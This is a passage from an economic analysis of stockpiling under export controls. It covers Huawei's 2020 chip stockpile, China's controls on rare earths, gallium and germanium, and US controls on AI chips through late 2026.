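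Barrett overstates how sharply Huawei's consumer business slowed in 2020. Barrett's article puts the business's growth at 45.1% in 2019 and 3.3% in 2020. The 2020 figure matches Huawei's accounts, as do the article's figures for growth in total revenue and net profit from 2018 to 2020. But Huawei reported consumer growth of 34% in 2019; 45.1% was the figure for 2018. Growth of 45.1% in 2019 would have added about 145 billion yuan to consumer revenue, more than the 138 billion by which the whole company's revenue rose that year.

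After losing access to Google's services, Huawei built its own, including an app store. By the end of 2020, it described these as the world's third-largest mobile app ecosystem. They may have limited the damage, but Huawei's revenue outside China kept falling in 2021.

### Why base-station chips lasted longer

The most important chip in Huawei's 5G base stations, which connect phones in an area to the mobile network, was the Tiangang, designed by HiSilicon and made by TSMC. *Huawei out-hustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G* (2020), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Nation Thailand, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that TSMC began to increase production of the Tiangang in late 2019 and delivered more than 2 million before the deadline. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand for 5G, which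 suggests that even the manufacturer had trouble telling stockpiling from a growing market.

Huawei shipped about 20 million phones a month in 2019, so 2 million phone processors would have lasted three days. Chinese operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei had won more than half of their orders in 2020. That suggests roughly 345,000 Huawei stations a year, excluding exports. How long 2 million base station chips would last depends on how many each station needs and how many Huawei had already used by the deadline.

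| Tiangang chips per station | Cover if all 2 million were in stock | Cover if Huawei had already used a year's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 1.4 years | 0.4 years |

Huawei told Chinese operators that it had enough components to keep building through 2021 and beyond, which would have required at least 1.3 years' supply. The claim is plausible if each station needs only one or two of the chips, but if each needs three or four, it is true only if Huawei had used few of the chips before the deadline.

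The small numbers also made base-station chips easier to obtain. If the two kinds of chip take up a similar area of silicon, TSMC could have made room for the entire base-station stock by giving up three days' worth of Huawei's phone processors. Huawei could also start stockpiling base-station chips earlier, because operators use the same equipment for years and care less about whether its main chip is the latest. A phone maker needs a new processor for each year's best model, so it can't buy next year's processor before the design is ready.

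Although Huawei had stockpiled the main chip, it ran short of less important parts and replaced some of them with weaker Chinese ones, which could make its base stations use more electricity. It promised to pay part of the operators' extra electricity bills. A 5G station already used about four times as much power as a typical 4G one, so the promise could be expensive.

The stockpile also could not bring back lost customers. Huawei's carrier revenue was flat in 2020 despite China's rapid 5G construction. *Huawei grew in 2020 thanks to China* attributes this to losses in countries that had banned Huawei from their 5G networks. Carrier revenue then fell by 7% in 2021 and rose by about 1% in 2022. Huawei changed its business categories after that, but revenue in the category that includes telecoms networks grew by 2.3% in 2023. These figures don't show the sudden drop that running out of stock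 would have caused.

### What it cost

Huawei's operating cash flow, the cash its business brings in before investment and borrowing, fell by 61.5% in 2020, from 91.4 billion yuan to 35.2 billion. Barrett blames the rush to buy chips, but Huawei blames investment in areas such as cloud computing and research, higher depreciation, and a fall in the amount it owed suppliers.

The whole fall in operating cash flow came from changes in stocks, unpaid bills and similar items. By far the largest was a drop of 63 billion yuan in what Huawei owed suppliers. Before those changes, cash flow rose by 9 billion yuan, even though research spending rose by 10 billion. Depreciation can't explain the fall either, because it is an accounting charge that uses no cash.

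Barrett is therefore partly right, since some of the debt Huawei paid off was for stock it had bought on credit in 2019. But it was also paying for parts it had already used, and the accounts don't show how much of the 63 billion went on stored chips. Much of the cash squeeze was temporary, as operating cash flow recovered to 59.7 billion yuan in 2021.

Parts that Huawei could not use were a more lasting cost. It wrote off 16.5 billion yuan of inventory from 2019 to 2021, but only 1.4 billion of that in 2021. Either few of the remaining parts became worthless with age, or Huawei had already written off most of those that would. In 2021 it also reversed 3.7 billion yuan it had set aside for supplier contracts it could not cancel, because the expected losses had shrunk. That left contract losses of about 12 billion yuan, for a combined cost of roughly 29 billion (about $4.5 billion). This probably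 overstates the cost of stockpiling, since Huawei would have had some unusable parts and contracts even if it had bought only for normal production.

### Did the stockpile pay?

Barrett's article argues that the stockpile did not protect Huawei. The company's chairman blamed a lack of chips for the trouble in the phone business, and total revenue fell by 11% in the last quarter of 2020, just after the deadline. This judgement has held up well for phones, because four months' supply could not support a business that would have to wait three years for a new source of advanced processors.

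But the article appeared only six months after the deadline and hardly covers network equipment, for which the stock was much more useful. Huawei's gross profit in 2020, before research and overheads, was 37% of revenue. If the carrier business earned the same margin, about 78 billion yuan of extra sales, or a little over three months of carrier revenue, would have covered the 29 billion yuan loss. The Tiangang chips alone may well have protected more sales than that, unless Huawei could quickly have found another chip for its base stations.

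A more favourable view is that the stockpile gave Huawei time until Chinese-made chips appeared in 2023. That year Huawei launched the Mate 60, and its consumer revenue rose by 17%. Its total revenue grew at the fastest rate in four years, according to Kirton's *Huawei reports strongest growth in four years* (2024). Huawei also gained market share in the third quarter of 2023, when world smartphone sales fell to their lowest third-quarter level in a decade, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Global Smartphone Market Reaches its Lowest Q3 Levels in a Decade* (2023). Even so, its consumer revenue in 2023 was only 52% of the 2020 figure.

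For phones, the stockpile ran out too soon to explain this recovery. Huawei had sold most of its own processors by the middle of 2021 and the last of them about a year before the Mate 60. Qualcomm's chips did more than the stockpile to keep the range on sale, and Huawei could buy the best of these chips only because the American government allowed it. The favourable view is more plausible for base stations, where the stock may have lasted for most of the wait.

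The stockpile may also have helped indirectly, by protecting the revenue that paid for research. Huawei spent 161.5 billion yuan on research and development in 2022, a quarter of its revenue, although its operating profit that year was the lowest since 2014, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei's profits slump as it ups its R&D spending*. But Huawei held 416 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2021, so it could have kept paying its researchers for some time even if the network business had shrunk. It would have been harder to win back operators that had switched suppliers because Huawei could not deliver.

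### Telling old stock from new supply

Huawei's accounts can't show when it moved from stored chips to new ones. Its raw materials rose slightly in 2021, from 89.2 billion yuan to 91.6 billion, while the phone processors were running out, so Huawei must have been adding other parts. The measure of cover used earlier almost doubled, from 2.3 months to 4.4, because the business had shrunk, so the increase doesn't mean Huawei was becoming safer.

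Huawei's advance payments to suppliers almost tripled in 2021, to 25 billion yuan, which might mean that it was paying to secure new sources of supply. The worldwide chip shortage that year is another possible explanation, because it allowed suppliers to demand money up front from any customer.

The most direct evidence would come from opening Huawei's products. A chip's structure shows the process used to make it, and markings on the package often show when it was made. A chip designed after September 2020 can't have come from the stockpile. A chip with an older design could have been stockpiled or made later, so investigators would need to know where and when it was made.

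Sales volumes also help distinguish stockpiled chips from new ones, since a stock can only shrink while a factory can keep supplying. They indicate that HiSilicon's phone processors returned because of new production. Counterpoint had found the old stock exhausted in 2022, yet HiSilicon's revenue from phone processors grew by 178% in the year to the third quarter of 2024, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei's HiSilicon chip unit shows stunning year-over-year growth in Q3*. For base stations, steady revenue could reflect either a large stock or an early switch to new chips. To determine which, investigators would have to open base stations from successive years and find the first one whose main chip was made after the deadline.

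## Mineral stocks and China's export controls

Huawei stored chips because the United States could cut it off. With minerals, China can cut off other countries because it refines most of the world's supply of several metals, and firms in Japan, America and Europe have had to decide how much to store. The most important of these metals are the rare earths, a group of 17 elements. Four of them account for most of the group's value because they go into the strong permanent magnets used in electric motors. Two of the four, dysprosium and terbium, are scarce "heavy" rare earths that improve a magnet's performance, especially at high temperatures. China makes about 94% of the world's supply of the main type of these magnets, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026).

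### Japan's reserve

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. China responded with an unannounced embargo on rare earths that lasted two months, according to The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. The price of dysprosium oxide rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 by August 2011. RUSI's *Japan’s Responses to China’s Supply Chain Dominance* describes Japanese firms rushing to build stocks during and after the embargo, which worsened this price bubble, which lasted more than a year.

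Japan now has a public reserve as well as company stocks. JOGMEC, a state agency, subsidises warehouse costs and the interest on loans for buying rare metals, according to the IEA's *International Resource Strategy*. It therefore bears much of the holding cost that would discourage a private firm. The usual target is 60 days' supply, about the length of the 2010 embargo, but it can reach 180 days for minerals with high geopolitical risk. The government generally keeps the quantities secret because publishing them could affect the market, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met its targets.

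Japan also tried to reduce its dependence on China. Magnet makers learned to concentrate dysprosium on the surface of a magnet, so that they needed less of it. In 2011 JOGMEC put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020, according to Solís and Tagami's *What lessons can be learned from Japan’s critical minerals strategy?*. CSIS's *Beyond Aid and Trade* puts the share at 93% in 2009 and 66% in 2025. Neither figure is a good measure of Japan's dependence on China for heavy rare earths, which Lynas began to process only in 2025.

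China tested these preparations after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke in November 2025 about defending Taiwan. Chinese customs recorded no exports of dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan from that month until at least May 2026, according to Reuters' *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026). China's commerce ministry gave no formal notice until January, when it announced a ban on exports for Japanese military use, about two months after these shipments had stopped.

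By August, Japanese manufacturers could get only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed, the pricing agency Argus estimated in Caixin's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare-Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026). A reserve lasts longer if it only has to cover a shortfall, as South Africa's oil reserve did. The table applies the same calculation to Japan's two targets.

| Share of need still arriving | 60-day reserve lasts | 180-day reserve lasts |
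|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 6 months |
| One-third | 3 months | 9 months |
| Two-thirds | 6 months | 18 months |

If two-thirds of supply had kept arriving from November 2025, a 60-day reserve would have run out around the end of April 2026, and a 180-day reserve would last until about April 2027. Argus expected new sources to take one to two years from August 2026 to reach large-scale production, so even the larger reserve would run out at least four months before then. The gap is probably wider for dysprosium and terbium than for rare earths in general. Companies also hold their own stocks, though, in addition to the public reserve.

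Those company stocks seem to have helped. In July 2026 the watchmaker Citizen told Reuters that the shortage had not affected its production, and the device maker Omron reported no significant effect. An analyst at Rakuten Securities said the damage varied across industries because companies had stored different amounts beforehand. Tagami thinks both kinds of stock mainly help with short shortages, which fits the figures in the table.

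### Four weeks' notice for gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, solar cells and fibre optics, would need licences from 1 August. The price of gallium rose 27% within the week, according to *China’s ‘first warning shot’ on export controls causes 27% jump in price* (Burton, 2023).

The table shows China's exports in tonnes. The figures come from Blackwood and DeFilippo's *Germanium and Gallium* (2024), Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs* and Global Times' *China’s exports of gallium, germanium soar in July ahead of export controls* (2023). The sources give different figures for July, probably because they count different products. The June figures are calculated from later totals and growth rates.

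| Month in 2023 | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| July | 5.2 to 7.6 | 8.0 to 8.6 |
| August | 0 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 0.001 |
| October | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Germanium exports in July were up to 3.7 tonnes above the average for January to May, which is about three weeks' supply. But exports had already been unusually high that spring. If the baseline is the average for the same part of 2022, buyers had taken more than five months' extra supply by the end of July. Buyers may have begun stockpiling well before the announcement, or demand may have grown.

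Gallium exports also jumped in July, but from a very low level. Even the highest estimate for that month is below the 2022 monthly average of 7.9 tonnes. Money can't have been the obstacle, since all the gallium that China exported in 2022 would have cost only about $24 million at the European price of June 2023. The market had been well supplied before the announcement, so some buyers may have felt safe. Others probably could not get extra metal made and shipped within four weeks.

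Licences took about 45 working days, or nine weeks, so an exporter that applied on 1 August could not expect to ship before October. Buyers needed enough stock to last more than two months while they waited for licences, even if China approved every application.

Prices inside and outside China moved apart. In August the price of gallium in China fell 9% as unsold metal piled up there. By February 2024 gallium cost $500 to $550 a kilogram in Rotterdam, about 70% more than in China, according to Fastmarkets' *China’s gallium export control continues to squeeze market, despite higher December exports*. The European price of germanium rose more slowly, and was up 16% by January 2024 and 56% by July. A shortage of raw material in China caused much of the later rise.

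Some of the gallium stored outside China belonged to traders. Fastmarkets' *Markets largely adjusted to China’s germanium, gallium, graphite export controls* reports that traders' stockbuilding pushed the price up further, and that a year after China announced its export controls, traders were reluctant to sell cheaply because they feared starting a fall in prices. Manufacturers could not count on buying those stocks at an affordable price. The stocks may still have helped American buyers after China banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024. Fastmarkets' *China’s tighter gallium, germanium export controls* suggests that these buyers could have been drawing on metal that reached Europe before licensing began.

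### No notice for rare earths

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. The rule took effect immediately, and a rare earth executive told Sanderson that a ship carrying magnets to General Motors had to turn back mid-voyage. The American rule of May 2020, by contrast, had let Huawei receive chips already in production.

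Magnet exports from April to June were about half their level a year earlier, according to the Financial Times' *China cracks down on foreign companies stockpiling rare earths*. They rose to 3,188 tonnes in June, more than double the May figure but 38% below June 2024. Exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Several manufacturers suspended production lines.

Most firms had only small stocks of rare earths. Trivium China's *Beijing warns against foreign stockpiling of REEs* (2025) explains that they had bought the minerals as needed to save on storage. Yet the gallium and germanium controls had given them almost two years' warning that China might restrict other minerals. In the reserve models described earlier, the best policy in such a period, when the threat is serious but its timing is unknown, is to build a stock gradually.

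The four weeks' notice in 2023 helped buyers less than might be expected. Germanium buyers gained perhaps three weeks' extra supply, and gallium buyers bought little more than usual. Rare earth buyers gained no extra supply, but the larger problem for all three groups was that they had not stockpiled more beforehand.

Prices of the seven controlled rare earths also rose sharply outside China, as Sanderson describes. These prices are a less reliable measure of scarcity than the gallium price because so little is traded at them.

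### How licences can prevent stockpiling

A ban announced in advance invites buyers to stock up, but a sender that already licenses each shipment can stop them. A buyer's stock grows only if it receives more than it uses:

change in stock = licensed purchases + supply from elsewhere − use

Suppose a motor maker uses 100 kg of dysprosium a month, has one month's supply in stock and has no other source. If China licenses exports of 100 kg a month to the firm, the stock never grows, however worried the firm is. If China licenses 110 kg, the firm needs ten months to add one month of cover. If it licenses only 90 kg, the stock is gone in ten months. By licensing no more than the firm uses, China can threaten a full ban for as long as it likes without letting the firm build up its stock.

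To set such a limit, the sender has to know how much each buyer uses. China asks applicants for detailed information about uses and final buyers, and Sanderson argues that this has given Beijing a better view of Western supply chains than many Western companies have. The gallium rules also required exporters to name the final user, which in effect stopped foreign traders from buying Chinese metal to hold for unnamed customers.

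In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had gone further and warned foreign companies that they would face shortages if they built large stocks of rare earths. The report relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said the authorities were deliberately limiting approved quantities to prevent stockpiling. China's commerce ministry did not respond to the newspaper, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Shah 2025, *China warns Western companies against stockpiling rare earths, FT reports*).

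The warning therefore remains unconfirmed, but there is better evidence that officials looked for stockpiling. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, reported that large orders attracted more scrutiny, especially if they exceeded the applicant's past average. Comparing orders with past purchases also discourages applicants from requesting more than they need. In the council's July 2025 survey, half of the members polled said most of their applications were pending or had been rejected.

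In October 2025 a Chinese vice commerce minister told more than 170 foreign firms and business groups that China would continue to approve legitimate transactions, according to Bloomberg's *China Gathers Foreign Firms in Bid to Reassure on Rare Earths* (2025). Officials decide what counts as legitimate, so they could keep that promise and still limit stocks.

China may also have licensed small quantities because its own supply of heavy rare earths was short. It imports much of that supply from Myanmar, where fighting and a new levy left exports 89% lower in March 2025 than a year earlier. Sanderson suggests that China may have imposed the April controls partly to keep scarce material at home. This would explain the low exports of dysprosium and terbium, but not the extra scrutiny of unusually large orders.

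Companies can sometimes avoid limits on quantity. The American motor maker Regal Rexnord, for example, moved some production to China so that it could export finished products instead of loose magnets. Despite the collapse in spring, China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024, so exports in the second half must have been well above the previous year's. Some buyers were probably refilling their stocks, although growing demand for electric motors could also explain the increase.

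The longer-term risk for China is that buyers who can't stockpile a mineral will pay for new supply instead. The US government committed almost $3 billion to rare earth companies in 2025 and 2026. But new mines and magnet factories take years to build, and a cap on stocks keeps buyers dependent on China in the meantime.

### Buying during the truce

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, including a rule that foreign firms must get a Chinese licence before selling certain products containing Chinese rare earths to other countries. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, China suspended these controls until 10 November 2026. It also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. The licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force.

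American buyers thus had a year's notice that restrictions might return and had reason to stock up, but rare earth figures show little sign that they managed to. A year into the truce, US rare earth imports were nearly 75% below pre-restriction levels, according to an analysis by the think tank CSIS described in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). China's magnet exports to the United States had recovered better, but fell to 512 tonnes in August 2026, 20% less than in July and 13% less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

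August may have been too early for a final rush, since importers in the 1990s began buying only two or three months before the votes on China's tariffs. But *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials were still complaining in November that magnets were arriving too slowly. That suggests short supply, rather than a lack of interest in stockpiling, was limiting purchases.

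*China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's worldwide magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, while it restricted sales to the United States and Japan. Buyers in other countries had more opportunity to stockpile, which may explain some of the record, but export totals can't separate stockpiling from higher use. Gallium and germanium would be a better test of buying during a truce, because American civilian buyers regained access to both until a fixed date, but these reports give no monthly figures for them.

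As the deadlines approached, China extended both suspensions by only two months. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October 2025 rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, about a week after the United States tightened its rules on AI chips, China extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) thought the new date roughly matched the timing of the wider trade truce.

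Two months leaves little time to stock up if each shipment needs a licence. If approval still takes the 45 working days that exporters reported in 2023, an American firm that ordered gallium on the day of the extension would get its licence in the last week of January, just as the suspension was due to end.

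## AI chip controls from 2022 to 2026 and what to expect of the next round

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The table covers five rounds of controls.

| Round | Notice | Savings clause | Orders or deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, advanced AI chips | 2 weeks | Goods in transit | Nvidia had expected $400 million of Chinese sales of the affected chips that quarter |
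| October 2023, slower chips made for China | 1 month announced, 6 days for Nvidia | Goods in transit | Chinese firms had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips |
| December 2024, high-bandwidth memory | 4 weeks | For some goods | China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory |
| April 2025, Nvidia's H20 chip | None | None | Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule |
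| November 2026, remote access and third countries | 3 days | 30 days for goods in transit, 90 days for existing data centre services | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October |

The Nvidia sales figures come from the company's statements to investors. The Financial Times reported the $5 billion of orders in August 2023, and Reuters reported Samsung's share in August 2024.

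The October 2022 rule gave two weeks' notice for chips, but a government letter in August had already stopped Nvidia from selling its two best chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* gives 17 November as the start of the 2023 rule, but officials told Nvidia on 23 October to apply it at once. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the December 2024 rules, including those on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, the best chip it could still legally sell in China.

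The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, came with the longest notice of these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it in January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. In May the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, so anyone who had spent those four months stocking up had paid the holding cost for nothing.

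### The rule of November 2026

The latest rule mainly concerns computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The bureau had held since 2009 that selling computing time was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy.

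Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on chip speed. Nvidia's H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

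The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It leaves chip designers in some countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad without a licence.

The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the bureau filed it, but buyers had informal warning much earlier. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, and *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September. The Wiley note calls the rule "long-awaited", but Morrison Foerster says the industry had not expected some of its provisions.

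An exporter with chips in a warehouse could have used the three days to put them on a plane, because a savings clause gives qualifying goods in transit 30 days to arrive. Chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in late November would show whether many exporters did this.

### Six million graphics cards

A month before the rule, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, and total Chinese orders exceeded six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. The card is made for powerful desktop computers, but it is among the best Nvidia chips that Chinese firms can still buy.

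One source said Nvidia had told its partners they might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Even if China got all of them, half of its orders would go unfilled. If it got 5 to 10% of its orders, it would receive 300,000 to 600,000 cards.

The orders probably exceed what the buyers want, because a buyer who expects rationing has a reason to order extra. If Nvidia divides the cards in proportion to orders, any estimate of how many cards buyers want depends on what fraction of their orders they expected Nvidia to fill.

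| Share buyers expected to get | Cards they wanted | Value at $11,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 million | $68 billion |
| 50% | 3 million | $34 billion |
| 25% | 1.5 million | $17 billion |
| 10% | 600,000 | $7 billion |
| 5% | 300,000 | $3 billion |

The table probably exaggerates the range. Buyers may not have expected such severe rationing when they ordered, and Nvidia may favour established customers over those with the largest orders. The Reuters report also doesn't say whether buyers paid deposits or can cancel for free, which would affect how much they were willing to inflate their orders.

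Much of the remaining demand seems to come from firms that need the chips now. By the end of October, a server with eight H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. A firm that planned to store the chips would have less reason to pay that much than one with work waiting for them, since newer chips will soon reduce their value.

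Chinese buyers may have ordered more of the RTX PRO 5500 because they feared another cut-off. They moved to slower chips after the 2022 rule and to the H20 after the 2023 rule, and the United States later restricted both. They have good reason to expect the same for this card. Their own government may also have pushed them towards it by limiting imports of the H200.

### The H200 chips in Hong Kong

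Nvidia's H200 chip is faster than Chinese chips but older than Nvidia's best. In January 2026 the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips like it to China and began to review each application under strict conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out those conditions. The United States approved ten Chinese companies as buyers.

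The Chinese government then limited the purchases. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each over the previous few months. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models. Beijing wanted companies to run the models on Chinese chips.

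Chips piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing limited imports. The pile is not evidence that Chinese firms were preparing for a ban, since they wanted to use the chips immediately. Beijing's policy is almost the reverse of Japan's, which subsidises companies to store imported rare metals. It resembles Arad and Hillman's case for producing at a loss, because each H200 that stays out of China leaves a customer for a Chinese chipmaker that needs production experience.

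The figure of 600,000 is also uncertain. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China only $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200. If those sales covered all the chips in Hong Kong, each chip would have cost $4,000, about a third of the price of the less powerful RTX PRO 5500. Either many of the chips arrived earlier, or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sold, or the sources' number is too high. If Nvidia or its distributors still own the chips, Chinese buyers can't rely on getting them.

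The chips could still serve as a reserve later. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips held there already count as exported to China. A new ban on shipments would come too late to keep them out, although their licence conditions would still apply. If each of the ten approved companies took 10,000 chips every three months, 600,000 would last 18 months. If the chips lost 30% of their value each year, the last ones would be worth about two-fifths less by then.

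On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a day after the United States filed its new rule, and Nvidia's chair said national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia might have been withdrawing early, as many exporters to Russia did. But it also had a commercial reason to stop, because so many chips were already stuck in Hong Kong.

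### Signs of another round

Since the November rule, American officials and legislators have talked about further controls. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and he promised stricter procedures for selling the next generation of chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). Representative Michael McCaul expects both parties to support legislation in the next Congress (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

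New export controls could also come through the annual package of policy legislation. White House officials gave congressional staff their views in late October on export control measures it might include, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

Several existing measures also have deadlines this winter.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 19 December 2026 | The savings clause for goods in transit ends |
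| 31 December 2026 | Last day for chip designers to apply for approved status |
| 10 January 2027 | The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the November rule close |
| About 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies need a licence to continue |

The Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions from listed organisations to companies they own at least half of. The United States suspended it for a year in November 2025, then extended the suspension by two months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The suspension now ends on the same date as China's pause on its wider rare earth controls.

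The suspension resembles the yearly votes on China's tariffs in the 1990s. Buyers know when it is due to end and what restriction would probably follow, but not whether the government will extend it again. If they respond as importers did then, sales to these affiliates should have risen before 9 November, when the first suspension was due to end, and dipped after the extension.

### More notice will add few deliveries when chips are scarce

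A longer notice period helps buyers only if the seller has stock, has spare production capacity or is willing to delay other customers' orders. Gallium buyers gained little from four weeks' notice in 2023, and Huawei's 120 days' notice in 2020 helped mostly with chips that TSMC had already started making.

Nvidia can make at most 250,000 RTX PRO 5500 cards a month in 2027. If it fills 5 to 10% of China's orders, China will receive 25,000 to 50,000 a month. With a month's notice of a ban, Nvidia could send China at most about 200,000 to 225,000 more newly made cards, and only if it sent China every card it made. It could also send cards from its warehouses.

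If Nvidia can't expand production, deliveries to China should rise only modestly during a short notice period. They would rise much more if Nvidia made other customers wait, which it might do if Chinese buyers offered more money or if it expected to lose the Chinese market for good. If deliveries to China rose sharply without a fall in deliveries elsewhere or in Nvidia's inventory, that would show that supply was less tight than the October report suggests.

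### Orders will overstate stocks

The RTX PRO 5500 orders are a good test of order inflation. If Chinese buyers ordered more cards than they wanted, many should cancel orders, as Hewlett-Packard's resellers did, when Nvidia offers more cards, even if the price and the rules stay the same.

If the buyers pay for nearly all six million cards as supply grows, the orders were real. They might be buying that many because they need more computing than outsiders think, or because they are stockpiling.

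A new ban before 2027 would spoil the test, because it would end the orders without showing how many the buyers wanted.

### Stored AI chips will give limited cover

Months of cover means something different for AI chips than for oil, because running a chip doesn't use it up. A buyer that gets extra chips early can install them at once if it has enough electricity and space. After a ban, its existing chips keep working for years, but it can't add more to meet growing demand.

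If a company has spare computing capacity *s*, as a fraction of what it needs now, and its needs grow by a fraction *g* a year, the spare capacity lasts

12 × ln(1 + *s*)/ln(1 + *g*) months.

| Spare capacity when the ban begins | Needs grow 50% a year | Needs double each year | Needs triple each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 7 months | 4 months |
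| 100% | 21 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 200% | 33 months | 19 months | 12 months |

Doubling an oil reserve doubles the time it lasts, but if a company's computing needs double every year, doubling its total number of chips adds only one year. This calculation assumes that no chips fail and that software doesn't become more efficient. It also leaves out foreign competitors that can buy newer chips, and this competition could make the company's older chips uneconomic while they still work.

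HBM is more like the parts Huawei stockpiled. Chipmakers use it up, so a stockpile can run out, and a newer chip design may need a type that nobody stockpiled.

Stockpiles of finished AI chips should resemble Huawei's stockpile of phone processors more than its longer-lasting stockpile of base-station chips, because buyers care a great deal about having recent AI chips. This prediction would be wrong if a leading Chinese AI company kept pace with foreign rivals for three years using chips it bought before a ban, without new foreign chips, rented computing or good Chinese substitutes.

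Chinese buyers also have to consider that the rules may loosen, which makes stockpiling less attractive. A company that stockpiled H20s before April 2025 would have seen the better H200 become legal nine months later. American buyers similarly put off purchases before NAFTA's tariff cuts.

### Repeated rounds will raise normal stocks

Companies that have lived through several rounds of controls are likely to keep larger stocks even when no deadline is near. Huawei did so from 2018, and Japan pays its firms to do the same with rare metals. Chinese buyers of AI chips have had regular warnings. After the October 2023 rule, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that further updates were likely at least once a year.

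However, most foreign buyers of rare earths still held small stocks in April 2025, almost two years after the controls on gallium and germanium. Companies may also respond by changing suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the chip designer Biren has replaced relevant foreign components and services with Chinese or in-house ones, and that two other designers are working with domestic suppliers. But shares in Biren and two of its rivals fell to their lowest since listing, so investors seem less sure that the switch will be easy.

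Chinese firms' stocks should remain large relative to use during quiet periods, mainly for parts they can't yet make well, such as advanced memory. This prediction would be wrong if several Chinese server and chip companies let stocks of those parts fall back to early 2022 levels while the threat of controls remained.

### Sellers may leave before a ban
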